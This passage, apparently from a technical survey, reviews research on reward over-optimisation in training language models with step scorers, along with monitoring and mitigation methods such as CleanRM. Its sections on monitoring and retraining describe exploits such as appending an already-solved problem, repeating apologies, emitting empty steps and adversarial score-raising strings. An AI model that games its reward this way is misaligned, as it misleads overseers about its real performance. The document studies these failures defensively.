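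Two surveys also warn against choosing a scorer by its accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that accuracy may not predict how well a scorer works in search or reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that reason before scoring did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when policies trained against them.

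Scoring errors matter most among the highest-scoring solutions. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse training that maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength c, for moving away from the starting model. This training multiplies the probability of a solution with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/c). If the starting model's scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and c = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of its solutions grows to 63% of the trained model's output. The analysis assumes that equally good solutions get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a model raising its score through style rather than quality.

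Trusted labels should therefore go mainly to high-scoring outputs from the current policy. In the example where 2% of solutions are correct, the scorer passes about 12% of all solutions, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about 12 that passed. Checkers still need a small random sample to find correct solutions that the scorer rejects. They should also record whether each solution finishes the problem, since a correct opening step can earn a high score by itself.

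### Over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* means that a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for reward models that score whole responses. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They trained other reward models on its comparisons of pairs of responses, then optimised policies against those models.

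They measured how far a policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model). If d is the square root of this distance, the gain in true reward followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial improvement and β the later loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N does best at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 samples. With more samples, the chosen response gets worse.

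The labels in this experiment had no errors because the response with the higher true score always won the comparison. Over-optimisation still happened, which supports the view that it can come from how a scorer generalises.

If true reward and the scorer's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. True reward therefore rises more slowly than the score but never falls. If it does fall as the score rises, that is evidence that the scorer's errors are not simple random noise of this kind.

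Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits useful optimisation. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL distance allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in quality and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so a larger K can't raise the limit. Doubling the comparisons raises it by only 4%. Results from experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fitted this pattern closely, with and without random label noise. But engineers can't use the formula to decide when to stop training, because they don't know p and the experiments didn't include systematic errors.

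Training against a step scorer can also raise a model's success rate and then lower it. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on text games with household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The step scorer learned from Monte Carlo labels on 10,000 runs. The success rate started falling after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the step reward on validation tasks kept rising.

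*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that not every curve has a peak. A scorer that adds the same constant to every true reward does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. With some other scorers, true quality falls from the start, so engineers who wait for a peak would miss the problem.

### Monitoring a run

A basic procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a set of problems with trusted answers and step labels out of training.
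2. At each checkpoint, plot the policy's step reward and its answer accuracy on those problems.
3. Track response length, the number of steps and the KL distance from the starting model.
4. Have people label a fresh sample of the current policy's solutions, mostly highly scored ones.
5. If reward and accuracy part, stop the run or retrain the scorer.

The trusted set becomes less reliable if engineers also use it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and their results on 200 problems vary independently. The best will score about 57% by luck. A separate set, used once at the end, gives a fair estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy.

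Comparing reward with accuracy can reveal large failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate rewards for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while its reward stood at about 0.50.

Smaller declines are easier to detect if every checkpoint answers the same problems. If two checkpoints each answer a different set of 200 problems, a five-point fall in accuracy could easily be chance. But if they answer the same 200, and 12 answers go from right to wrong while only two go from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Answer accuracy still doesn't detect faulty steps that lead to right answers, but people can find these in the fresh sample.

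Both increases and decreases in length and step count can be signs of gaming. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies split or merged their steps depending on the reward rule. Some also appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the scorer graded that one instead. Neither measure detects gaming that changes only the wording, and a longer response may simply contain more reasoning. Limiting or extending length may not fix the cause. In *What Broke & Why*, training collapsed again after engineers doubled the maximum length.

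The KL distance between a trained model and its starting model can stay small while the trained model gets much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning and tested it on 84 held-out examples. Accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the KL distance rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. The distance can also grow a lot when nothing important changes. If the trained model always opens with a harmless sentence that the starting model wrote 1% of the time, that adds log 100, or 4.6, to the distance. If a final answer goes from right half the time to always wrong, that adds only log 2, or 0.7.

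Some training programs penalise KL distance from the starting model to prevent gaming. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but didn't increase the true reward at a given distance.

Fresh labels can miss rare exploits. If 1% of solutions use one, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Sampling highly scored solutions makes finding one more likely, because successful exploits get high scores. The checkers shouldn't see the scores.

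How to respond to reward gaming depends on when it is caught and what caused it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reported results from the last checkpoint before gaming began, which requires having saved one. In PURE, one collapse came four training steps after the first warning, so widely spaced checkpoints could miss the whole episode. Accuracy and reward may also never rise together. When Tiwari and colleagues trained on very hard problems, accuracy stayed near zero while the reward rose, which is reason enough to stop. If the freshly labeled steps are wrong but have high scores, retraining the scorer may help. If the steps are correct but the solutions are unfinished, engineers need to change the reward rule instead.

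A stress test before training can't replace these checks. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, their string raised a small Skywork scorer's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack failed on the Qwen scorer, whose average score fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Yet the Qwen scorer gave full reward to a single empty sentence in the training run described earlier. The attack left the flawed steps in place, whereas a policy can avoid low scores by leaving out the mathematics.

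### Using several scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors they don't share. If each scorer's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scorers lowers the variance to 0.625. Adding more scorers can't lower it below 0.5.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies trained on the average of n reward models. If the models have no bias on average, the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If they share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased average.

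*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this with four language models from different families as judges, including the policy itself. The reward was smoother than with a single judge. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising.

Disagreement between scorers could in principle warn of over-optimisation without trusted labels. Choudhury tested this by training several scorers on different parts of the data. All their scores rose during over-optimisation, so the ensemble gave no warning. Scorers with different training methods might share fewer errors, but checking this requires trusted labels.

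### Retraining the scorer during training

A scorer can also learn from the policy's latest outputs. In each of three rounds, Choudhury labelled new runs, trained a new scorer on them and then trained the policy against that scorer. The policy's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. This retraining requires labels that remain reliable as the policy changes, and these labels did because they were based on the games' own signal of whether each task had succeeded.

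*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used simulations with a known true reward. Retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

Another approach updates the reward model continuously. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies. The policy then repeated them until training collapsed. The paper's method gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which change during training even for the same text. These states may show that the policy has changed, but engineers still need trusted labels to know whether its new outputs are better.

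Fixing one flaw can also lead the policy to exploit another. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a policy that could exploit three kinds of flaw. When the researchers blocked two, the policy concentrated on the third. Training on the true reward suppressed the exploits, but they returned quickly when the researchers restored the flawed reward. After repairing a scorer, it is therefore safer to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the exploits began.

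### Combining many noisy labels with a few clean ones

Trusted labels can also correct a scorer's training data. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for preference feedback, which in that paper means yes-or-no judgements of whole responses. It doesn't test reasoning steps.

Earlier loss corrections used one pair of error rates for all labels. CleanRM trains a small network to estimate separate rates for each response. With a and b again as the rates of accepting bad work and rejecting good work, the method replaces a label y, which is 1 or 0, with

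(y − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a "yes" becomes 1.17 and a "no" becomes −0.5. A good response gets a "yes" 90% of the time, so its corrected label averages 1. A bad response gets a "yes" 30% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0.

Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine these rates, so CleanRM calibrates them with the clean labels. It matches noisy examples to clean ones by *optimal transport*, which pairs up two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two examples is small when their responses have similar hidden representations and the corrected label agrees with the clean one. The network learns rates that lower the total mismatch. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with the backward correction described earlier, using each response's own rates.

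The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. They don't say how many labels were clean, but one of their datasets, HelpSteer, has about 37,000 responses, so its clean set could have held up to about 1,850. The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the model's scores explain. A negative R² means the scores are less accurate than always predicting the average.

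| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best other method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best other method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM improved on the best alternative by 0.013 to 0.052. Correcting with a single error rate gave weak results, which supports the earlier argument that such corrections fail when error rates vary between examples. However, other methods had lower average absolute error than CleanRM on all three datasets. The comparison also leaves out a model trained only on the clean 5%, so it doesn't show how much the noisy labels added.

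Pan and colleagues simulated the label errors from another reward model's predictions, which may make them easier for a network to learn than a person's mistakes. They also trained policies with the corrected reward models, and the policies gave safer responses. But they trained for only 20 updates, partly to avoid over-optimisation, so the result doesn't show whether CleanRM prevents policies from gaming the reward model.

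The correction formula would work for step labels, but estimating the rates would probably be harder. "12 × 8 = 96" and "12 × 8 = 86" look almost the same, so a mistaken "correct" label on the second could closely match a clean label on the first. Monte Carlo labels may also accept nearly every mistake on easy problems, which pushes the rate a towards 1 and makes the correction erratic, as explained earlier.

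CleanRM is therefore a reasonable candidate for training a step scorer, but its published gains don't show that it would work for this. A direct test would keep human labels on 5% of PRM800K, use Monte Carlo labels for the rest, train a scorer with CleanRM and measure it on ProcessBench. The test should include a scorer trained on the human labels alone for comparison. Even if CleanRM did better, engineers would still need fresh labels during reinforcement learning.
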